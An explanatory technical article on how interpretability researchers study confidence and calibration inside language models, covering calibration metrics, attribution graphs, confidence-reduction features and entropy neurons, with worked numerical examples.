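# How researchers find confidence-related features inside language models

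## What confidence and calibration mean inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, picks one and repeats. The model is confident when one token has nearly all the probability and unsure when the probability is spread over many tokens. Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Engineers have measured calibration from the outside for years by comparing confidence scores with outcomes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the computations inside a network, try to find which internal parts make a prediction more or less confident, and whether those parts also keep confidence in line with accuracy.

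### From the residual stream to a probability

Given the prompt "The capital of Australia is", a language model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, the running vector at each position. After the last layer, the residual stream at "is" holds everything the model will use to predict the next token.

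Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, set out the remaining steps. The final normalisation (in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a step called LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, so that the vector always comes out at about the same size. The unembedding matrix then converts the vector into one raw score, or logit, per token. In the smallest GPT-2 this step goes from 768 numbers to 50,257 logits. Last, the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities p:

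pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that the vocabulary has only three tokens, and that "Canberra" gets a logit of 4, "Sydney" 2 and "Melbourne" 1. Softmax gives them 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. The usual measure of how spread out these numbers are is entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely, which for three tokens gives 1.58 bits. Here it is 0.76 bits. Halving every logit changes the probabilities to 62.9%, 23.1% and 14.0% and raises entropy to 1.31 bits. "Canberra" still ranks first, so the model's best guess is the same and only its confidence has dropped. Entropy neurons can cause this kind of change from inside the network. They lengthen the residual stream in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number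 and shrinks all the logits together.

### Three things called confidence

The first thing researchers call confidence is the spread of the token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that this is the only kind of confidence that exists by construction. For an answer of several tokens, researchers multiply the token probabilities and usually correct for length. The drawback is that token confidence reflects wording as well as fact. When asked for Australia's capital, a model may divide its probability between "Canberra", "The" and "It", and the resulting entropy reflects three ways of starting the same correct answer.

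An internal signal of being right is a pattern in the model's activations (the values its components take on a given input) that separates questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Researchers usually look for this pattern with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. Verbalized confidence is what the model writes when a user asks how sure it is.

Different measures of a model's confidence in the same answer can disagree. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2025), Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues describe a user who asks a chatbot for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The chatbot gives a definite figure and, when asked about its confidence, replies that it is "100% confident", but the figure fails a fact check. Suppose the model had also assigned a token probability of 55% to that figure, with the rest on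 other numbers, and a probe of its internal activations had estimated a 30% chance that the answer was correct (both values are invented). Its confidence would then be 55%, 30% or 100% depending on the measure, so none of the three could be used in place of another.

Studies have found that a model's verbalized confidence can disagree with other measures of its confidence. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, includes a question on which token confidence was 80% for the correct option but verbalized confidence was 65% for a wrong one. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models on factual and mathematical questions. Verbalized confidence had almost no correlation (0.086) with the probe readings or with the agreement among repeated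 answers to the same question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) studied models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It found that the direction in the residual stream that best predicted accuracy was almost at right angles to the one that best predicted verbalized confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04, where 1 would mean the same direction.

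The internal signal needs the most caution, because a probe picks up whatever helps it predict its training labels. Ghosh and colleagues trained theirs to predict whether a model's repeated answers would disagree, not whether they were wrong. On factual questions, a classifier given only the words of the question usually did as well as the probe did at the first layer where the probe became informative, so the early signal may only reflect that certain kinds of questions are hard. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answer was correct, then tracked the probe's reading through a conversation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but it also rose when the model repeated a wrong one, which a signal of truth would not do. Tran interprets it as a signal of persistence, but the pattern did not hold up on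 new questions in four of the six models.

### Scoring ten answers by hand

Measuring calibration requires a confidence for each answer and a record of whether the answer was right. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five of its answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are right. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are right. Its accuracy is 6 out of 10.

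Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers of similar confidence into bins and measures the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose there are two bins, each with half the answers. Average confidence is 0.9 and accuracy 0.8 in the first, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so ECE is 0.15. The model is overconfident in both bins because its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

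The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, calculated without bins, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. In the example, the four right answers at 0.9 add 0.01 each to the total, and the wrong one adds 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total for the ten answers is 2.25, which gives a Brier score of 0.225.

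AUROC measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer does in 2, and the two tie in 10. AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or 0.71, compared with 0.5 for chance.

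Now replace the ten confidences and leave the answers as they are:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five answers, 0.6 on five | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 on the first five, 0.4 on the others | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

In the middle row, the model always gives its overall accuracy, the base rate, as its confidence. All answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.6, so ECE is zero and calibration is perfect. But every pair is a tie, so a user could not use the confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. The same holds for any accuracy p. Each right answer, a share p of the total, has a squared error of (1−p)², and each wrong answer, a share 1−p, has a squared error of p². The Brier score is therefore p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p), which is 0.24 for p = 0.6.

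The uninformative model has a better ECE than the model in the top row, even though the top-row model partly separates good answers from bad. The Brier score more sensibly favors the top-row model, but only slightly. The bottom row keeps the top row's ranking of answers and corrects the confidence values, which improves ECE and the Brier score and leaves AUROC unchanged. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that if the chance of a right answer in a given context is p, no confidence value can bring the expected Brier loss there below p(1−p). A model can therefore do better than the base-rate score only by giving different confidences to answers with different chances of being right.

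Ghosh and colleagues found a result close to the middle row. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, ECE was 0.033 for verbalized confidence and 0.068 for agreement among repeated answers. Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE because, after calibration, it stayed near the base rate. Agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how well a score sorts answers into groups with different accuracy, and the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). A low ECE reported without an AUROC or Brier score is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise its errors. ECE also changes with the number and width of the bins.

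### How well calibrated the models are

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether the probabilities of T5, BART and GPT-2 were well calibrated on question answering and reported "a relatively emphatic no". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reported better results, which much later work builds on. They tested models from the AI company Anthropic with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. The prompt labelled each option with a letter, and they used the probability the model gave to a letter as its confidence in that option. This avoids the problem of one answer having several wordings. In this format, the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Calibration generally improved with model size, and it also improved when the prompt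 included a few solved examples.

The result depended on the format. When the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell. They also had models propose an answer and then judge whether it was true or false. They called the probability a model gave to "true" P(True). It was poorly calibrated and stayed near 50% unless the models were given solved examples, which made its calibration reasonably good.

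Kadavath and colleagues came closest to an internal signal with P(IK), the probability that "I know". They added a small output to the model and trained the whole network to predict, from the question alone, how often its answers would be right. On held-out trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC of 0.864. This ability carried over only partly to a passage-completion task, where the same classifier, without further training, had an AUROC of 0.606. Its Brier score there was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

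Kadavath and colleagues' main results concern models trained only to predict text. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect such models to be calibrated, provided they can predict from the question how their own answers will be distributed. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues found that models trained further on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, and that dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed this. This is the same kind of operation as halving the logits in the "Canberra" example. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) also compares versions of six newer open models on multiple-choice questions, and finds the instruction-tuned versions more accurate but worse calibrated.

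*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the verbalized confidence of 15 commercial models on 200 private questions with four options each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, and a single human volunteer scored 0.105. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time (0.25 × 0.75). A model that always states a confidence equal to its accuracy p scores p(1−p), so one that is right 70% of the time would also do worse than this baseline, at 0.21. Such a model could never score above 0.25, however, and the worst score in the test was 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The test is small and uses questions chosen to provoke errors of confidence, so the scores do not carry over to ordinary use.

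The evidence on how well internal signals track correctness is mixed. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports that a probe in an 8-billion-parameter forecasting model was better calibrated than the probability the model wrote, with an ECE of 0.044 versus 0.093. But *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that activations just before the answer in Google's Gemma 3 27B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59.

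Comparisons between kinds of confidence can also reverse with a small change in how confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it when measuring its token probability. The average AUROC of token confidence rose from 0.568 to 0.757, moving from below that of verbalized confidence (0.702) to above it.

### Features, and how to test what they do

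The smallest unit researchers examine is the neuron, one entry in the hidden layer of an MLP. It reads from the residual stream, takes some activation value, and adds its own fixed output vector back to the stream in proportion to that value. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers another set of units. It is a separate network, trained to rewrite the model's activations x as a sum

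x ≈ b + Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are directions from a large learned dictionary, and all but a few of the strengths aᵢ are zero on any one token. Each direction with its strength is a feature, and with luck it responds to something a person can name, such as legal language or the end of a quotation. A transcoder also uses a large dictionary and few active features, but it takes the input of an MLP and reproduces the output. Its features therefore stand in for the layer's computation, and researchers can trace how a feature in one layer contributes to features in later ones. Both are approximations, and what they fail to reproduce stays unexplained.

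In activation analysis, researchers record when and how strongly a feature is active across many texts. They then look at what the texts that activate it have in common, or check whether its strength rises and falls with a quantity such as entropy.

In ablation, researchers remove a component's contribution and measure how the output changes. Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron to its average value over a reference set of text, which removes the information it carries about the current token but keeps its constant effect. They compare the model's entropy, top prediction and loss (its prediction error) before and after.

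Attribution estimates how much a feature contributes to a later feature or to a logit by following the connections between them. Its simplest form, direct logit attribution, multiplies a component's output by the unembedding matrix. Stolfo and colleagues point out that this ignores the component's effect on the final normalisation, so it can miss a neuron that scales down every logit by increasing the number the normalisation divides by.

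Activation analysis alone cannot show that a feature affects confidence. A feature for rare surnames might be active mostly on questions the model is unsure about, yet removing it might not change any probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that activations at the last token before the answer carried a weak signal of the confidence the model would later state, but changing them had no detectable effect on that confidence. The same interventions at a position after the answer had a large effect. Even when ablating a component changes confidence, this does not establish that the component mainly regulates confidence, because removing a component the model needs for reading the question will also change entropy.

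## Attribution graphs and the features that push down the likely next word

A large language model has too many components for researchers to ablate each one and see whether the model becomes more or less sure. Attribution graphs narrow the search by showing, for a single prompt, which features contributed most to the next word and whether each one raised or lowered that word's logit. Researchers at Anthropic drew these graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, and often found features that lowered the logit of the word the model was about to produce.

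### Building the graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, begin by swapping out the MLPs for a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike an ordinary transcoder, which covers a single layer, it has features that read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The activations of the features at layer ℓ are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) · x(ℓ))

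where x(ℓ) is the residual stream, W_enc(ℓ) is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is the sum of what the features at that layer and all earlier layers write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k = 1 to ℓ

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so it is only a rough imitation. In an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder led to the same top token as the original MLPs on about half of the test prompts. The researchers used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence.

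To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, as fixed error terms, so that the logits equal those of the original model exactly. They also hold two things at the values they had in the original run. One is the attention patterns, which set how much each position reads from every other. The other is the denominators, the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide. Nothing nonlinear then remains between the output of one feature and the input of the next, and a contribution becomes a simple product:

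edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

The weight is the sum over all direct routes from the source s to the target t, through the residual stream and attention heads. If a feature has an activation of 2.5 and a weight of −0.6 to the logit for "Austin", its edge to that logit is 2.5 × −0.6 = −1.5.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They take the absolute value of every edge, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and call the resulting matrix A. The total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is then

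B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold. They compute influence from the absolute values of the edges, so a feature with a large negative edge can stay in the graph, which matters for studying confidence. They mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative, but this would give no credit to a feature whose only strong effect is to lower the output.

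The pruned graph describes the replacement model, so it can only suggest hypotheses about the original model. The researchers test these by changing a feature's activation in the original model and measuring the effect on later features and the output. On 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. Agreement was much worse many layers downstream.

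Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. Ameisen and colleagues warn that an intervention will almost always confirm a direct effect, because the effect is calculated from the same weights in both the graph and the intervention. Suppose a feature in the last layer has a negative weight to "Austin". Subtracting the feature will almost automatically raise the logit for "Austin", which confirms the sign of the weight but does little to explain why the model has such a feature.

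### The "Austin" and "rabbit" features

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one of their prompts, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to activate a group that the researchers label "say Austin". This group raises the logit for "Austin". When the researchers inhibited the Dallas features, the model gave other state capitals instead. The graph also contained a late-layer feature that is active in contexts where "Austin" is the likely next token and has a strong negative weight to "Austin".

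Researchers found a similar feature when the model wrote a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature active just before the last word lowers the logit for "rabbit" but raises the logits for "ra" and "bit", pieces of the same word.

Lindsey and colleagues label these "confidence reduction" features, with a question mark after the name. They suspect that the features help regulate the model's confidence in its outputs, but they are unsure of the exact role, why the features are so common, and why they are prominent only in late layers. They give two examples and no count, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it is hard to say how common the features are in general.

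Researchers may find features that push down the likely next word mostly in late layers partly because of how they recognise them. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiplied the output direction of each SAE feature by the unembedding matrix and looked for features whose scores concentrated on a coherent set of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of such features was near zero in the first layers and above 50% in the last. An early feature could also make the model less sure of "Austin" by weakening the "say Austin" features, but researchers would miss it because it would have no strong weight to the word itself. This cannot fully explain the pattern, because the share was also high in the first layers of the two Gemma 2 models Liu and Deng tested, and in a cross-layer transcoder even an early feature can write directly to the last layer.

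### Searching for more of them

The two properties that Lindsey and colleagues describe can serve as a search procedure for any model that has a transcoder:

1. Multiply each feature's output direction by the unembedding matrix and list the tokens whose logits it lowers most.
2. Run the model on a large body of text. Wherever the feature is active, record the token that comes next and the token the model ranks first.
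3. Keep the feature if the same token stands high in both lists, far more often than it would if features and token lists were paired at random.
4. Ablate the surviving features on new text and measure the change in probabilities, loss and calibration.

Both lists are necessary because a search for negative weights alone would pick up features that make the model more confident by lowering a rival word. In the 18-layer model, for example, Ameisen and colleagues found that features related to basketball raised the logit for "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and lowered the logit for "football". A search among millions of features will also turn up some matches by chance, so the third step needs a comparison with random pairings.

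Liu and Deng provide some evidence that the first step finds real effects. They ablated 100 token-related features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and compared each with a feature of the same size that had no clear link to any token. Depending on the layer, the token-related feature changed the logit of its associated token more in 88% to 100% of the pairs. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the other features. However, they looked at the tokens each feature raises most, whereas finding confidence reduction features requires looking at the tokens each feature lowers most.

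The tools for such a search already exist. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library for making attribution graphs on popular open-weights models. The library computes the direct effect of every active feature on the output logits and lets users set features to any value. However, as of October 2026, no published study appears to have ablated the features Lindsey and colleagues describe and measured the effect on calibration.

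To see what such an ablation would measure, suppose only three tokens matter after the Dallas prompt, and their logits without the suppressing feature are 7 for "Austin", 4 for "Houston" and 3 for "Dallas". The feature has the edge of −1.5 from the earlier example, so it lowers "Austin" to 5.5 and doesn't change the other two (all these numbers are invented).

| Token | Logit without the feature | Probability | Logit with the feature | Probability |
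|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austin | 7 | 93.6% | 5.5 | 76.6% |
| Houston | 4 | 4.7% | 4 | 17.1% |
| Dallas | 3 | 1.7% | 3 | 6.3% |

"Austin" is still the most likely next token, but the model now gives it a clearly lower probability. A language model's training loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The feature raises the loss by 0.20 when "Austin" comes next and lowers it by 1.30 when any other token does. It therefore reduces the average loss only if "Austin" comes next less than about 87% of the time (1.30/1.50) in the contexts where the feature is active.

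### Older relatives

Before cross-layer transcoders existed, researchers had found parts of models that work against the likely answer. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads copy "Mary" to the output. Others, which the researchers named negative name mover heads, lower the logit for "Mary". They guessed that this protects the model from large losses when it is wrong.

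McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads on ordinary text in *Copy Suppression*. If the model is about to predict a word that has already appeared in the context, the head attends to the earlier appearance and lowers the word's logit. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) described suppression neurons with a comparable effect. These neurons lower the logits of a related group of tokens and become common in the last layers.

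The closest parallel to the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a finding about whole layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied factual recall and found that late MLP layers lower the logit of whichever token is most likely. The features in Claude 3.5 Haiku also involve MLPs, act late, and push down the leading candidate. The 2023 finding did not depend on a transcoder.

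Other kinds of suppression are less closely related to confidence. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked a suppressing head through the training of Pythia 160M, a small research model with public checkpoints. Between steps 2,000 and 3,000, the head's attention to the second mention of a repeated subject rose from 0.009 to 0.849, and its direct effect on that subject's logit went from −0.03 to −1.34. The effect reached −6.22 by the end of training. But the repeated subject is the wrong answer in sentences like the one about Mary and John, so lowering its logit helps the model answer correctly rather than making it less confident.

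*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) reports that 17% of the neurons in layer 9 of OLMo-1B, an open research model with 16 layers, are "conditional depletion" neurons. Roughly speaking, these neurons remove a direction from the residual stream when they detect it there. Layer 9 is in the middle of the network, where a neuron may be removing intermediate information rather than a prediction.

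### What the features could be for

Of the possible explanations, hedging is closest to what Lindsey and colleagues suspect. Confident mistakes add a lot to the training loss, so training could produce features that lower the probability of the most likely next word. By the arithmetic above, such a feature reduces the loss only where the model would otherwise be overconfident. The Dallas prompt does not look like such a case because the capital of Texas is not in doubt, but the wording may still be uncertain. A text could continue with "the city of Austin" or "located in", and a feature that lowers "Austin" might reflect that uncertainty.

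Late suppression does not always help. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested models on counting the characters in a word. Probes could read the count from the models' activations, yet the last layers moved probability away from the correct answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the second-to-last layer's MLP took away about 4% of probability on average, the last layer's attention heads 9% and its MLP 8%. The measure also counts increases in the probability of wrong answers, so these figures do not isolate features that lower the probability of the correct one. Still, they are a reason not to assume that late suppression improves calibration.

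The features might instead correct an overshoot. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "Texas" and "say a capital" features raise the logit for "Austin" both directly and through the "say Austin" features. Evidence that reaches the logit by several routes could push it too high, and a later feature could bring it back down. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a general pattern of this kind. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between their contributions. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it.

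That makes it plausible that models learn correction, but the reversal is probably not the same mechanism as confidence reduction features. It was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, while those features are prominent only in late ones. Patrawala and colleagues also found no reversal in GPT-2, the model in which researchers first described negative heads and suppression neurons.

The "rabbit" feature may reflect a choice between tokenisations. A model can write "rabbit" as one token or as several, so a feature that lowers the whole word and raises "ra" would shift probability from one tokenisation to the other. The model would look less confident about its next token even though it was just as confident about the word. This doesn't explain why the feature also raises "bit", which can't begin the word and so wouldn't help produce "rabbit" directly after "starving". That boost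 may be a side effect of the direction the feature writes in. Lindsey and colleagues report nothing similar for "Austin".

The last possibility is that the transcoder created the features. It is trained only to make the sum of its features close to the MLP output. A "say Austin" feature that is too strong in some contexts, paired with a negative feature that cancels the excess, could achieve this even if the model contains no separate suppressing part. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give reasons to take this seriously in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Across 13 open-source transcoders, they looked for features that closely match a single MLP neuron in both what they read and what they write. Such features recurred when they retrained a transcoder from a different random start. The remaining features varied more between training runs and did not match how the real MLP responds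 to small changes in its input.

Their results also suggest a simple source for some suppressing features. In the gated MLPs of many current models, a neuron can take positive or negative values, and its output vectors are opposite in the two cases, so a transcoder needs one feature for each sign. If a neuron raises "Austin" when positive, the feature for its negative side will have a strong negative weight to "Austin". That feature would correspond to a real part of the model, but not one that exists only to lower confidence. In the late layers of Gemma 3, features that match a neuron made up 58% to 83% of all feature activations, depending on model size.

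An artefact cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues saw late MLPs lower the most likely token without using a transcoder. It could still account for particular features. Hedging and correction are harder to tell apart, since both end with the same lower probability. They differ in what sets the strength of the feature, and researchers could test that directly:

| Explanation | Test | Result in its favour |
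|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Compare contexts in which other features raise the token equally strongly | The feature is stronger where the token is less often right |
| Correcting an overshoot | Strengthen the "say Austin" features and leave the prompt alone | The suppressing feature grows with them, whatever the accuracy |
| Choosing a tokenisation | Ablate the feature and add up the probabilities of all spellings of the word | The total hardly changes, but the single token gains |
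| Transcoder artefact | Train a second transcoder and compare both with the neurons | The feature does not return and matches no neuron |

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers ablate an attention head, neurons in the final MLP partly make up for the loss. Some of these neurons had been cancelling the head's contribution and cancel less once it is gone. In one of the experiments, the thousand neurons with the largest changes accounted for around half of the total change in the layer. A researcher who removes a feature that promotes "Austin" may therefore see only a small drop, because the neurons that suppress "Austin" now suppress it less. Measuring the promoting features and the suppressing neurons in the same run would show how much of the effect this hides.

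### What fixed denominators leave out

An attribution graph can show a feature that lowers the logit for "Austin" because the feature has a direct weight to that logit. Entropy neurons have almost no such weight, since they work through the final normalisation. The graph does not show their effect because Ameisen and colleagues hold the normalisation denominators fixed.

Suppose the part of the final residual stream that the unembedding matrix reads has length 3. A neuron then adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it, in the effective null space, the directions that barely affect the matrix's output. By Pythagoras' theorem, the total length rises from 3 to 5. The normalisation now divides by 5 instead of 3, so every logit shrinks to three-fifths of its value. Logits of 7, 4 and 3 become 4.2, 2.4 and 1.8, and the probability of "Austin" falls from 93.6% to 79.6%. The graph, however,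 holds the denominator fixed at 5. The neuron's edge to each logit is its activation multiplied by a weight of about zero, so the graph attributes almost none of the 14-percentage-point drop to it. If the neuron has no strong edges to other features, pruning removes it.

Researchers could tell the two cases apart by checking the probabilities of the other tokens. The odds of "Houston" against "Dallas" stay at 2.7 to 1 when a feature lowers only the logit for "Austin", but fall to 1.8 to 1 when all the logits shrink by the same factor.

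Intervening on the original model would also reveal the effect, because the original recalculates its denominators. But researchers usually choose interventions from the graph, where the neuron does not appear. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the missing denominators are one reason their replacement model gets the size of perturbations wrong, even when it gets the direction roughly right.

Fixed attention patterns hide part of copy suppression in a similar way. A graph could show a negative edge from a word's earlier appearance to its logit. It could not show that the head attended there because the model was already about to predict that word, which is what makes copy suppression a response to the prediction.

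To find entropy neurons, researchers have to rely on ablation, with the final normalisation free to change.

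## Ablating final-layer neurons that flatten the prediction

Engineers usually train language models with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, so a neuron should keep a long output vector only if it helps lower the loss. In the last layers of GPT-2, however, researchers found neurons, called entropy neurons, whose very long output vectors barely changed any logit.

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, came across such neurons while browsing diagrams of GPT-2 Medium's computations. They gave the model 100 factual prompts that it completed correctly. Each of the last six layers had at least one neuron that was among the 100 most active of the layer's 4,096 neurons more than 85% of the time. These neurons had unusually long output vectors but spread their effect fairly evenly over the vocabulary. Katz and Belinkov guessed that they add a roughly constant bias to the residual stream, but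 did not test this by changing the neurons' activations.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) independently found the same kind of neuron in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ranked the neurons of a retrained GPT-2 Medium by the size of their weights. Most of the neurons with the largest weights responded to the token that marks the start of a text. The 15th in the ranking was neuron 23.945, which is number 945 in layer 23, the last layer (counting from zero). Its effect on the logits varied less across tokens than that of any other neuron in the model.

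Gurnee and colleagues suspected that neuron 23.945 works like temperature, a number by which users can divide all the logits to make a model's output more varied. They set the neuron to increasingly large values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising neuron 23.945 sharply increased the number that the final normalisation divides by. Entropy also rose, while the true next token kept roughly the same rank. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident.

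They also found a neuron in the second-to-last layer, 22.2882, that writes in almost the opposite direction (a cosine similarity of −0.886). Raising its activation made the model more confident. A vector can shorten the residual stream only by cancelling something already there. If the stream has a component of 5 along some direction, adding −3 leaves 2, while adding +3 makes 8. This might also explain why raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy, which Gurnee and colleagues left open. That would happen if the stream already pointed the other way.

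Forcing a neuron to chosen values shows what it can do, but not whether the model uses it that way on ordinary text. Stolfo and colleagues used ablation to test this in June 2024. Their most detailed results come from two models that are old by 2026 standards, GPT-2 Small (2019) and LLaMA2 7B (2023).

### Finding candidates from the weights

Stolfo and colleagues first looked for final-layer neurons with a long output vector and an even effect on the logits. They measured evenness with a score called LogitVar. If w is the neuron's output vector and uₜ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, then

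LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (uₜ · w) / (‖uₜ‖ ‖w‖)

Each term is the cosine similarity between the neuron's output and one token's row. The score uses the variance of these terms rather than their size because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. For example, adding 3 to every logit multiplies every exp(z) by about 20, and this factor cancels when softmax divides by the total. A neuron with a low LogitVar therefore has little direct effect on the probabilities, whether it leaves the logits unchanged or shifts them all together. A suppression neuron, which lowers the logits of a few related tokens, would score higher.

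GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons in its final layer, and Stolfo and colleagues selected six with a low score and a long output vector.

The weights alone cannot show that a neuron regulates confidence. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes GPT-2 models that researchers fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The entropy neurons in these models still had long output vectors and low logit variance, so a search based only on weights would have selected them even though the normalisation they act through was gone.

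### Total and direct effects

To see how the six neurons affect the output, Stolfo and colleagues used mean ablation, replacing each neuron's activation n with its average n̄. If x is the final residual stream before normalisation, the ablated stream is

x′ = x + (n̄ − n)w

They then ran the last steps of the model in two ways. In one run, the normalisation used the denominator that belongs to x′, as it would in an ordinary run. In the other, they kept the denominator from the original x. Averaging over tokens gives three quantities:

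total effect (TE) = average of |loss with x − loss with x′|

direct effect (DE) = average of |loss with x − loss with x′ and the old denominator|

mediated share = 1 − DE/TE

Suppose ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 when the denominator is held at its original value. The change in the denominator then accounts for 80% of the neuron's effect, which is the mediated share.

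Stolfo and colleagues measured the share of each neuron's effect that goes through the denominator, rather than how much the neuron changes the denominator. A neuron that strongly raises one token's logit can also have a long output vector, which changes the denominator a lot, but its direct effect is large too, so its mediated share stays low.

The test used 25,600 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and compared the six entropy neurons with 100 randomly selected neurons. The total and direct effects did not differ significantly for the random neurons. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, in some cases only a small fraction of it.

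This result counts against the idea that the neurons only add a constant. If they did, each neuron's activation would always equal its average, and mean ablation would change nothing. The entropy neurons' activations must therefore vary from token to token, and that variation must affect the output.

The effects are absolute values, so a large total effect means that ablation changed the loss a lot, but doesn't show whether it made the predictions better or worse. The mediated share can also be negative, because a neuron can lower the loss by one route and raise it by the other, which can make the direct effect larger than the total effect.

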